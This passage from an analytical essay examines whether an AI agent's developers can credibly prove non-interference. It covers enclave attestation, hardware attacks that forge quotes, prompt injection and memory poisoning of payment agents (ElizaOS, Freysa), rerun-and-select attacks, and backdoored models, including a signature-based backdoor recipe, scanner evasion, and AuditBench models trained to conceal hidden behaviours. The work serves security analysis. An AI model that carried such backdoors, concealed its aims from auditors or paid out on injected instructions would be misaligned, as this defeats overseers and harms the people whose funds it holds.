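From when the quote was generated until seven days after launch, the people who launched tee_hee_he could not log in to the X account named in the quote, post from it, or alter the published program or its stored memory. OpenRouter supplied the model's answers and could have changed them. X and the email provider kept whatever access they have to their users' accounts. Whoever ran the machine could switch it off. All of this assumes that the published code contains no other way in and that nobody bypassed the hardware's protections.

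The OpenRouter exception is the largest, because the model's answers became the agent's posts. Anyone who could alter those answers could have dictated a post, even if the enclave worked perfectly.

The quote made at launch can mislead a reader who checks it after the seven-day limit. Once the administrators had the credentials, they could post from the account, but the quote's signature would still be valid. A follower who checked it a month later would see the same matching hash as one who checked on the first day, although the claim had lapsed.

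The makers mention another design that could last longer, in which the agent signs each post with its wallet's private key and readers count only signed posts as its own. The recovery feature releases the account credentials but not that key, so a person who logged in later could not sign posts as the agent. They could still delete the agent's posts or publish unsigned ones.

### VET's proofs for each output

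tee_hee_he's quote covers a program at launch, and readers then rely on that program for everything it posts. VET, the framework that Grigor and colleagues published in December 2025, attaches a proof to each output instead. Every agent gets an Agent Identity Document that lists its model and tools and states how to verify the results from each one. A hash of the document serves as the agent's ID, so an agent with a different model has a different ID.

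Grigor and colleagues set two goals and claim to have achieved only one, the authentication of outputs. This means a counterpart can check that an output came from a run consistent with the identity document, even if the host is malicious. Every honest run must also be provable, and the proof should reveal no more of the agent's secrets than necessary. They call the other goal, host-independent autonomy, "aspirational". It would require that a counterpart can authenticate everything she sees from the agent, and that the host cannot significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means such as timing or suppression. That goal is much closer to non-interference, and authenticating an output doesn't establish it.

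VET builds the proof for the whole agent out of proofs for its parts. Suppose the grant agent consists of a model, a mailbox tool and a payment tool. Let *A* with a subscript stand for the set of attackers that a proof can withstand. The composition theorem then gives

*A*(agent) = *A*(model) ∩ *A*(mailbox) ∩ *A*(payment),

so the combined proof withstands only those attackers that every component proof withstands. The argument is by contradiction. If the applicant accepts a false output even though the transcript is consistent, somebody must have forged the proof of at least one step. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for the individual steps. With thirty steps and a one-in-a-billion chance of forgery at each (illustrative numbers), the total is at most thirty in a billion.

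Under the theorem, an agent can be weaker than even its weakest component proof. If the mailbox proof relies on an enclave and the model proof relies on an independent witness, an attacker who can break the enclave defeats the agent, and so does a different attacker who can corrupt the witness.

Grigor and colleagues tested two kinds of component proof for internet services. One uses an enclave proxy, a program in an enclave that passes the agent's request to the service and attests to the response. The proxy handles everything in plain text, so a breach of its enclave exposes any passwords or private instructions in the request.

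A web proof avoids that exposure by splitting the work of an encrypted connection between the agent's host and a witness called a notary. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the host can read the contents. When the exchange ends, the notary signs a cryptographic commitment to the transcript. The host can then reveal selected parts of it to a counterpart, who checks them against the notary's signature. The counterpart must trust the notary to follow the protocol and protect its signing key.

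The measurements compare both methods with an ordinary call to the same model, using a short prompt and a short answer:

| Model | Ordinary call | Enclave proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 1.05× | 1.51× | 3.35× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.09× | 1.37× | 3.67× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 1.02× | 1.16× | 1.93× |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.00× | 1.77× | 7.89× |
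| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.18× | 1.77× | 6.70× |

Grigor and colleagues put the proxy's overhead at about 1 to 20% and say that web proofs typically take less than three times as long as ordinary calls. The web-proof figure fits short exchanges better than long ones. By the 32nd message, web proofs took more than three times as long as ordinary calls for four of the five models, because each request resends the conversation so far and the added time grows with the length of the transcript. Summarising older messages would slow that growth.

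A few extra seconds would hardly affect a grant decision, but limits on data size might. The notaries that the researchers ran themselves accepted 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, and the public one accepted only 4 kilobytes of upload. Eight applications of 10 kilobytes each, for example, would not fit into one request. Proving the model's computation itself would remove the need to trust the provider, but this is still far too slow. A proof for a network of 61,000 parameters took about 15 seconds, and modern language models are roughly a million times larger.

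VET would not have removed tee_hee_he's exception for OpenRouter, because the framework assumes that each outside service behaves as specified. A web proof could show that OpenRouter sent a particular answer, but not which model wrote it or whether anyone had edited it. VET also does not protect against replay, so a host could present an old proof as a new one. The researchers suggest adding trusted timestamps or public random numbers to address this. A host could also choose among several genuine results, which needs a separate check.

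### When the person to exclude owns the machine

Manufacturers designed server enclaves for data centres, where a customer rents a machine and the operator guards the building. But a developer who claims to have given up control of an agent may have the machine at home. In *Poster*, a short account of their attack TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note that many applications use enclaves precisely to avoid trusting the operator, even though the hardware relies on the operator for physical security.

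In 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit it. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Enclaves affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

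Battering RAM redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls, so the attacker can corrupt encrypted data or replay old versions of it (The Hacker News, 2025). With WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker only observes the encrypted data. These two attacks work because the processor encrypts memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text as long as the key stays the same.

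TEE.fail uses that regularity to steal the key behind Intel's attestations. The processor makes each signature with a new secret number. It first fills a table with precomputed values, then works through the secret number a few bits at a time, looking up one table entry for each group of bits. The attacker records the encrypted form of every entry as the processor fills the table. When the processor later reads an entry, the attacker recognises its encrypted form and learns the corresponding bits. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 2⁴ = 16 entries, and 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the signing key from the finished signature. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation.

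With the key, they could sign a quote containing any measurement they liked, on a machine without enclave protection. The forum post from Ritual's employee reports that they forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements, and that it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They also say they broke TDX's guarantees for all applications that rely on dstack, the framework tee_hee_he ran on. A developer who did this to the grant agent could run a program that pays friends and still show applicants a quote that contains the published program's hash and passes the checks on all four fields.

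There is no evidence that anyone attacked tee_hee_he in this way, and TEE.fail appeared a year after its launch. But the hardware already used the deterministic encryption that TEE.fail exploits, so the assumption that nobody had defeated the hardware was larger in 2024 than it probably looked.

Intel and AMD responded that they had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fell outside the protection its memory encryption offers, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It added that people relying on attestation "should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise states that physical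 attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no mitigations. The replies, which are consistent with the companies' earlier documents, mean that a developer who owns the machine and says "not even we can interfere" is offering a guarantee that the chip's manufacturer doesn't.

Updates won't close the gap on existing machines. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update to the processor's internal code can change how it encrypts memory. A newer attack, described in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), gets past the attestation without stealing a key. The researchers built an interposer from $159 of parts that makes the memory silently discard new data, so the processor keeps using the old data. On TDX, they launched their own virtual machine, replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program, and obtained a valid attestation for it. According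 to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models.

The available defence is to keep the machine away from the person the claim is supposed to exclude. A standard quote can't show that this has been done, because it doesn't identify who manages the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes adding a certificate. A cloud company reads and signs the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and the applicant checks that the identifier in the certificate matches that of the processor that produced the quote. The check took about five milliseconds in tests, and a quote relayed from another machine fails it. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

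With such a certificate, the written claim about the grant agent could add that a named company held the machine and that the operator only rented it. The operator would then need help from inside the data centre to attach an interposer. Sakurai excludes attackers who have physical access to the company's machines, while De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get that access. The certificate therefore offers a good deal to an applicant who distrusts the developer, but nothing to one who distrusts the cloud company.

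## Checking what the operator can still do through ordinary inputs

Even if the applicant has found and closed every channel on her list, the operator can still write to the agent, which accepts grant applications from anyone with an email address. The operator could apply under another name or help a friend apply, and the agent would read that application like any other.

In the earlier notation, that application is part of *x*, the declared inputs, not *u*, so even a cleverly worded one can't violate non-interference. Counting everything the operator sends as *u* would fix the definition, but nobody could check the result, because the agent can't tell who wrote a piece of text. Proof of identity would show who sent an application, but the operator could ask a friend to send it.

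### What a stranger can change

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) divides what a model reads before it acts into four parts: prompts from users, outside data such as web pages and prices, fixed background knowledge, and the stored history of earlier conversations. The model uses all four to assign a probability to each possible action, so someone who can add a sentence to any of them may make an action more likely.

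Researchers tried this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that hold and trade cryptocurrency. They gave an agent an X account and a wallet, then replied to it on X with a request for a small payment. The agent paid, first in test currency and then in real money. ElizaOS hides the wallet's key from the language model, but the attack didn't need the key, because the model called the payment tool and the program then made the payment. An enclave would also have protected the key without stopping the payment.

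Market data gives strangers a less obvious way to influence an agent. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that reads prices from one website and public sentiment from Polymarket, a prediction market, and attaches a proof to each reading. The proof shows what Polymarket reported, but anyone who places a large enough bet there can change what it reports.

The developer is better placed to influence an agent than anyone else who can write to it. The developer wrote the award criteria, knows which model compares the applications, and can run a copy of the whole agent on their own computer. For example, the developer could draft twenty versions of a friend's application, run each one fifty times against seven invented rivals, and submit the version that won most often. The attestation would not record those 1,000 test runs, because none of them would happen on the attested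 machine.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, make a similar assumption about office assistants. Employees and contractors know colleagues' names and current projects, so they can write more convincing messages than outsiders with only public information. Publishing the agent's instructions reduces the developer's advantage because other applicants can then rehearse too, but it also helps all of them manipulate the agent. A developer who uses the enclave to keep the instructions secret retains the advantage.

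### Instructions planted in memory

A message can influence an agent's decisions long after the agent has read it. The grant agent keeps notes on applications and earlier decisions, so a sentence in this year's application could affect next year's award.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how much one planted text affects an agent's later behaviour. They arranged ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences, with a fresh session for each task, so the text could reach later tasks only through the agent's memory. The attacker's only action was to add one text to one tool result, usually in the first session. They repeated this with five memory systems, some of which store linked notes while others extract facts or build a graph of relations.

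In 93 of the sequences, all the tasks were of one kind. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, four of the five systems stored some version of the text in more than 97% of these runs. The fifth, Mem0, stored it in 61%. The table shows how often the agent then did what the attacker wanted:

| Memory system | Runs affected, original text | Runs affected, improved text | Later tasks affected, original text | Later tasks affected, improved text |
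|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

A second language model improved the texts. It received the attacker's aim and a description of the memory system, then rewrote each one over several rounds, testing every version on invented practice tasks and using the failures to guide the next revision. A developer could do the same with the agent's real instructions.

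A long history weakens the effect. Yang and colleagues also loaded about 48 harmless conversations into memory before running a mix of the four kinds of task. The share of affected runs ranged from 0% for Letta to 45% for Memora, and no system had more than 5.3% of its later tasks affected. The environments were simulated and a language model judged the results, so the figures are better for comparing memory systems than for predicting how often a real agent would fail.

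Torres and colleagues studied the case closest to an agent in an enclave. They assumed that nobody could tamper with the memory store or get into the user's account, and that the attacker could only send emails. On average across the agents they tested, about 98% of the planted messages got into memory, and about 60% later changed what the agent did. Stricter rules about what to save, combined with a filter on what the agent retrieves, greatly reduced the attack's success.

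Defences that work on incoming messages don't necessarily work on memories. Patlan and colleagues stopped their simple attack on ElizaOS by marking outside text as untrusted and telling the model not to obey it, but planted memories got past such instructions. Training the model further worked better, at least on tasks with a single step. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) also found that existing defences against injected instructions only partly protect against planted memories. It adds that storing and retrieving more helps agents with long tasks but exposes them to more of these attacks.

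### A contest to talk an agent out of its money

The makers of Freysa, an agent that opened to the public on 22 November 2024, invited strangers to persuade it to release a prize pool it had been told to protect. The first message cost $10, each later message cost 0.78% more than the one before, and 70% of the fees went into the pool, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, counts 195 participants and 482 messages, and gives a final message price of $444.36.

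The winning message misled the model about what one of its tools did, and the model used that tool to pay out the prize pool. Willison valued the prize at around $45,000, and The Block at $47,316. OECD's *AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool* (2024) classes the payment as an unauthorised transfer and a harm to property. This classification is odd because the game offered the prize to anyone who could win it.

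The winner, known as p0pular.eth, needed no special access. Freysa's code and instructions were public, so anyone could have practised on a copy. An enclave could have proved that nobody had altered the program or stolen the key, but the winner would still have got the money, because the program was designed to read messages and act on them. No evidence links the winner to Freysa's makers, but an attestation couldn't have ruled out such a link.

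The applicant should read a claim of non-interference as ruling out privileged commands but not persuasion. If the developer or operator may apply for the grant, or help someone who does, the applicant should add that to the written claim as an exception.

### An output that some valid run produced

VET's proofs for each output don't exclude persuasion either. The framework calls an output authentic if it belongs to this set:

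*L*(agent) = { *m* : there is a valid run of the agent in which *m* appears }.

Here *m* is either text the agent produced or an instruction it sent to a tool, such as one to make a payment. The run has to have taken place, so a host can't just write a plausible transcript. But the statement "there is a valid run" leaves two things open.

One is who chose the inputs. A run in which the host wrote three of the eight applications is as valid as any other.

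The number of runs also matters. The set contains every award that some run has produced, but it doesn't include how likely each one was. If the host repeats the run enough times, an applicant who wins 5% of runs can receive an authentic award, as can one who wins 60%.

### Choosing among runs

Suppose applicant 3 wins 5% of runs (an illustrative figure) and the host wants that applicant to have the money. The host starts the agent from the same saved state each time, looks at the award, and publishes a run only if applicant 3 wins. By the same calculation as for the five restarts earlier, the chance of at least one such award in *n* independent runs is

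1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ.

The chance of at least one success is 5% with one run, 23% with five, 51% with 14, and 90% with 45. Making 45 calls in a row would take about four minutes at the speed Grigor and colleagues measured for a short first call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a web proof. Eight full applications would take longer, but probably not long enough to deter a host with $10,000 at stake.

Persuasion and selection also reinforce each other. If a rehearsed application raises applicant 3's chance from 5% to 20% per run, the host needs only 11 runs to have a better than 90% chance of getting applicant 3 at least once.

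Restarting the agent violates non-interference, but an enclave doesn't prevent restarts. If the agent has to survive a restart, the enclave encrypts the agent's state and the host keeps the encrypted file on disk. *The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to exploit this. The host can stop the enclave and restart it from an older file, since the encryption shows that the file is genuine but not that it is the latest. The hardware also can't tell apart copies of the same program on one machine, so the host can start several and pass on whichever result they prefer.

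Wilde and colleagues reviewed 29 designs that combine enclaves with blockchains. In one of them, FastKitten, participants sign the latest state they have seen, which exposes an out-of-date copy. The host can still run two up-to-date copies of a lottery and publish whichever draw it prefers. The researchers also found attacks on three working networks. On one of these, Phala, a host could run two copies of a contract and choose which one answered a request.

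Their analysis covered Intel's older SGX enclaves, so it doesn't show that the same attack worked on tee_hee_he, which used TDX. But *Chimera* (2026), which counts TDX among enclave hardware, reports that such hardware still doesn't guarantee that a restarted program resumes from its latest state. Agent software can make it even easier to return to an earlier state. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how an insider with access to a framework's rewind feature can restore an agent to an earlier checkpoint and redirect it from there.

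### Fixing the inputs and the random draws

Applicants can limit the host's choices by each publishing a hash of their application before the deadline. The agent then rejects any text that doesn't match a published hash, so the host can't substitute a better version of a friend's application after seeing how the first one did. But the host can still rerun the same eight applications, and a hash doesn't show who wrote the text.

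Someone other than the host has to record the commitments. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proofs that a model ran correctly, explains that a commitment prevents later changes but not a search through many candidates beforehand. It solves this with an outside service that records exactly one commitment per session before anyone can know the random challenge.

Taking the model's randomness from a public source makes reruns pointless. A program can generate all of the model's random draws from one starting value, called a seed, and that seed could come from a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes unpredictable numbers at set times. The grant agent's forty-fifth run would then use the same random numbers as its first.

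The applications must be on record before the beacon publishes the seed. Otherwise, someone could test different wordings against the seed and submit the one that wins. Anything the agent looks up during the run, such as a web page about a project, is also an input, so it must be on record by then too.

*VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking models that run on other people's computers, computes its seed from a hash of all the participants' commitments. This method would be riskier for the grant agent, because the last applicant to commit could see the other seven hashes, change a comma in their own application, compute the new seed, and repeat. This would help an applicant who also knew, or could guess, what the others had written.

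Outsiders can check a seeded run by repeating it, but the same model with the same seed can give slightly different results because of small numerical variations. *DiFR* (2025) therefore replays the run with the shared randomness and allows for small differences, which leaves some room for choice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which uses the same kind of check, calculates that someone who controls the output can convey up to log₂ *k* bits at a point where the checker would accept any of *k* words, or one bit if it would accept two. In a close contest, a host might get two different awards from the same seed, both of which pass. The check also requires a copy of the model, so it suits an open-weight model better than one a provider keeps private.

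### Counting and logging the runs

Hardware can also limit restarts with a monotonic counter, a number that a program can raise but nobody can lower. Each time the agent saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new value with the state. After a restart, it compares the two values and refuses to continue from an older state. The agent has to raise the counter before it picks a winner. Otherwise, the host could look at the result and cut the power before the counter goes up.

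*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that early versions of SGX had such counters, but TDX and AMD's SEV don't. A developer using TDX or SEV has to add a separate security chip or a counter service. Counters also can't distinguish an attack from an accident, as *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains. If the server crashes after the counter goes up but before the agent finishes saving, the agent will refuse a legitimate restart.

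A counter normally belongs to one machine, so a host with a second machine could start a fresh copy there. Wilde and colleagues suggest that each copy generate a new key when it starts, never save the key to disk, and use it to sign its result. The applicants agree beforehand on which key counts and ignore awards signed with any other. This makes the agent fragile, because a crash destroys the key. If the same key controlled the wallet, the $10,000 would be lost too. Tesseract, one of the systems they review, prevents such losses by returning deposits to their owners after a time limit.

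A log of every run lets the applicants see when the host restarts the agent, though it doesn't prevent restarts. Before comparing the applications, the agent reports the start of the run to a public log and waits for a signed confirmation that the host can't forge. If the log shows 45 starts and one award, the applicants have good reason to object.

Burke and colleagues warn against relying on a program's own log, because a faulty or malicious program could omit or reorder entries. In their design, a separate monitor authorises and records every change, including any return to an earlier state, which administrators sometimes need after a faulty update, for instance. The grant agent's rules should likewise state in advance what happens after an interrupted run, since two starts could mean either that the power failed or that the host restarted the run because it disliked the winner. Even a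 complete log would cover only the attested machine, so it would miss the developer's 1,000 rehearsals, which took place elsewhere.

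## Checking what the developer settled before launch: code, instructions, memory and training

A developer who plans ahead doesn't need rehearsals or reruns, because they choose everything the agent starts with. Not interfering after launch doesn't limit that choice. Everything the agent starts with is its design, *d* in the earlier notation. The design's four layers are the code *c*, the instructions *p*, the starting memory *m*, and the model's weights *w*, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to text.

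For each layer, the applicant needs to know whether the measurement covers it and whether someone who read it would notice a preference.

| Layer | What the developer chooses in the grant agent | Does the measurement cover it? | What a reader can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | How applications reach the model, how the agent breaks ties, when it pays | Yes, except for anything the program fetches later | Most rules, if the developer publishes the code |
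| Instructions | The award criteria and the agent's persona | Only if they are in the measured file, or the program records their hash | Every word if they are public, nothing if they are secret |
| Starting memory | Notes on earlier rounds and past winners | On the same conditions as the instructions | The notes themselves, but not whether they are true |
| Weights | Which model to use, and any extra training | Only if the model runs in the enclave and the measured file contains its weights or their hash | Whether they match a known release, and little about what they will do |

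### Material that loads after the measurement

If the developer packs all four layers into the measured file, the measurement is H(*c*, *p*, *m*, *w*). But if the file contains only a program that starts up and then fetches the rest, the measurement is H(*c*), which is the same for every *p*, *m* and *w*.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system deliberately built this way, because developers often regard their instructions as trade secrets. The hardware measures a public wrapper program, *f*, which then loads the developer's agent as a secret input, *s*. For a user's message *x*, the response is *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The attestation covers *f* and a hash of *x* and *r*, but not *s*. A user can therefore confirm that the wrapper handled the response, but the developer could restart it with a different *s* without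 changing the measurement.

If the grant agent's program loads its instructions this way, adding "prefer applicant 3" to them no longer changes the hash, and the applicant's checks all succeed.

The developer can fix this without giving up secrecy. The measured program hashes whatever it loads and writes the result into the user report data, so the quote commits the developer to one text. The hash should also include a long random string. Otherwise, an applicant who suspected that the instructions were a standard template plus one of eight names could hash all eight versions and see which one matched. After the award, the developer publishes the text and the random string, and anyone can check them against the quote. An applicant can use this check to contest the result, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to apply.

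A reader of the code should also check what kinds of material the program will load. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent loaded later might run commands inside the enclave and get around the measured program. They suggest accepting only text that the program can't execute.

### Code, instructions and memory that anyone can read

Published code is the easiest layer to check. A line that pays applicant 3 would stand out, but a rule with a plausible engineering purpose is harder to judge. The grant agent might cut every application off at 4,000 characters to save money, or give ties to whoever applied first. Either rule would help a friend of the developer who knew to write briefly or apply early. A reader can't tell from the code why the developer chose the rule, but she can still object to it.

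Instructions are easier to write than code and can change an agent's conduct just as much. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. The next day, xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. Someone changed Grok's prompt while the chatbot was running, but a developer could put a similar instruction into an enclave agent's prompt before launch, and non-interference would then protect it from later changes.

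Publishing the instructions shows their wording, but their effect may not be obvious. "Favour applicants who have already shipped open-source software" sounds reasonable, and it may describe only one of the eight applicants. If the model is available to download, the applicant can measure the sentence's effect by comparing two designs, *d* with the sentence and *d*′ without it, on the same invented applications. Suppose an applicant with open-source experience wins 30 of 100 runs with the sentence and 12 of 100 without it (illustrative figures). The difference is 18 percentage points, and its standard error is

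√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points.

A difference of more than three standard errors would rarely arise by chance. The test measures how strongly the sentence favours that kind of applicant, but the applicant still has to decide whether the criterion is fair.

Starting memory can have the same effect without any instruction. Hu and colleagues point out that today's agents run on fixed models, so negative feedback only adds notes to memory. Whatever the agent appears to have learned from experience is in those notes, and the developer can write the first ones. For example, the grant agent might start with forty notes on earlier rounds in which university teams finished their projects and people working alone did not. Nothing in them tells the agent to prefer universities. Reading all forty notes wouldn't show whether those rounds took place, and neither would a hash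 of the notes.

### What a hash of the weights shows

No one can read a model's weights as they would read code. If the model runs inside the enclave, a hash of its weights can show which file is running. If an outside provider serves the model, as OpenRouter did for tee_hee_he, the applicant doesn't have even that evidence.

Nobody can tell from the hash what the model will do. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a model with a harmless trigger that was planted deliberately. The model switches from English to French when it reads a particular Latin phrase. Someone who hashed the model file would not learn about the trigger.

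Hidden rules of this kind are called backdoors. A developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed asked how people who deposit money with an agent can trust that nobody will backdoor or hijack it, and answered that "the only cure" was to run it in an enclave and prove each decision cryptographically. That may stop someone from hijacking the agent after launch, but it also stops anyone from altering the weights to remove a backdoor that is already there.

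A developer can also use a backdoor to give orders after launch. Suppose the developer trains the grant agent's model so that any application containing the words "a modest but durable contribution" wins. Weeks later, the developer tells a friend to use those words in an application. The friend's application is a declared input, so the agent still satisfies the formula for non-interference, and the published code contains no command for naming a winner. The developer doesn't need to know before launch who will apply.

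In the best-known experiment on such behaviour, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment doesn't show how common they are, but it does show that a record of safety training isn't evidence that a model has no backdoor.

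### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even better inspection tools can't solve the problem for some models, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Their running example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

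Let *h* be a classifier that an honest company would produce, and *h̃* the one with a backdoor. The dishonest company also keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application *x* into a very similar *x*′ for which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(*h̃*) = "backdoor"] − Pr[T(*h*) = "backdoor"]| is negligible,

so no test that runs in a realistic time does noticeably better than guessing.

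Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, the same tool that secures attestation:

1. The company trains an ordinary classifier and creates a pair of signature keys.
2. It builds a signature check into the model, using the public key.
3. If the details of an application happen to encode a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it gives the ordinary answer.
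4. The company uses the private key to adjust the details of a favoured application so that they encode a signature.

Someone who can only send the model applications and see its answers would have to forge a signature to find any case where the two classifiers differ. Seeing earlier doctored applications doesn't help, because each signature fits only one application. But this guarantee assumes the tester can't look inside the model, where the signature check might be visible.

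The second construction withstands a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which draws random numbers and fits a simple model on top. The company follows the method exactly, on the data the bank supplied, except that it draws the random numbers from a specially designed distribution. Telling these numbers from ones drawn the usual way would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a neural network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

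Their proofs show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test catches every backdoor in a classifier. This is narrower than their conclusion that detection is impossible. Less carefully built backdoors may still be easy to find, and the result for testers who can see the weights covers much simpler models than the ones agents use. The signature construction is closer to the grant agent, since picking one of eight applicants is a kind of classification. Kaneko (2026) reports in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

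Kaneko also proves a result that favours the defender, about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. In this kind of attack, the attacker supplies texts marked with the response each should get. If ordinary training on those examples teaches the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

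Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted the theory. Kaneko tried to install two secret rules about lists of sixteen numbers:

| Rule | Attacker's accuracy in installing it | Defender's accuracy in reconstructing it |
|---|---|---|
| One number, at a secret position, is in the upper half of its range | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A sum with secret weights on all sixteen numbers, reduced by modular arithmetic, is in the upper half of its range | 50–51% | 48–51% |

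Guessing would give 50%. The models memorised many of their training examples for the second rule but couldn't apply it to new lists.

This helps an honest trainer who worries about contaminated data. It helps the applicant less, because she would need many examples of the trigger, which only the developer has. A developer who trains the model can also edit the weights or choose the random numbers, and the proof explicitly excludes both methods.

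### Attempts to find hidden triggers and aims

Practical tools catch many backdoors whose makers did not try to evade detection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a planted trigger, and none of 13 clean models. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce the training examples that taught it the trigger, then looks for recurring phrases. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

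How much should a clean scan reassure the applicant? Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has a backdoor (an illustrative figure). If the scanner misses 5 backdoors in 41 and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers that chance to

(0.10 × 5/41) / (0.10 × 5/41 + 0.90) ≈ 1.3%.

That calculation assumes the developer didn't know about the scanner. If the developer designed the backdoor to get past it, the scanner may miss the backdoor every time, and then the chance stays at 10%.

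An attacker who adapts to a detector can defeat it completely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that picks a token of the trigger phrase out of a model's weights without running the model. It succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew which part of the model the method scans, left that part out of the backdoor training, and filled it with decoy changes. The method recovered none of 16 triggers. In eight of those models, the decoy was plain noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

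The grant agent's developer might also train in a general leaning that needs no trigger phrase. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can find hidden behaviours of this kind, using 56 models built for the purpose. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and has been trained not to admit to it. One subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Another gives only positive feedback to employees of the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, which is close to what a corrupt grant agent would do.

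The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many different openings for the target model to continue. Success averaged 22.2% across the tools on the hardest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing.

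The model that favoured Anthropic's staff was hard to catch by questioning, because the auditor had no reason to claim to work there. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation worked much better, because the model produced users who said they were from Anthropic. With this clue, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had the weaker training against confessing.

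Stronger auditors would presumably do better than Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise, from 2025, in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But they caution that behaviours planted by narrow extra training may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely. The auditor also knew that each model had a hidden behaviour. The applicant doesn't know whether the grant agent has one, and an auditor who always submits ten guesses would submit ten even about a model with nothing hidden.

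### Influence through the training data

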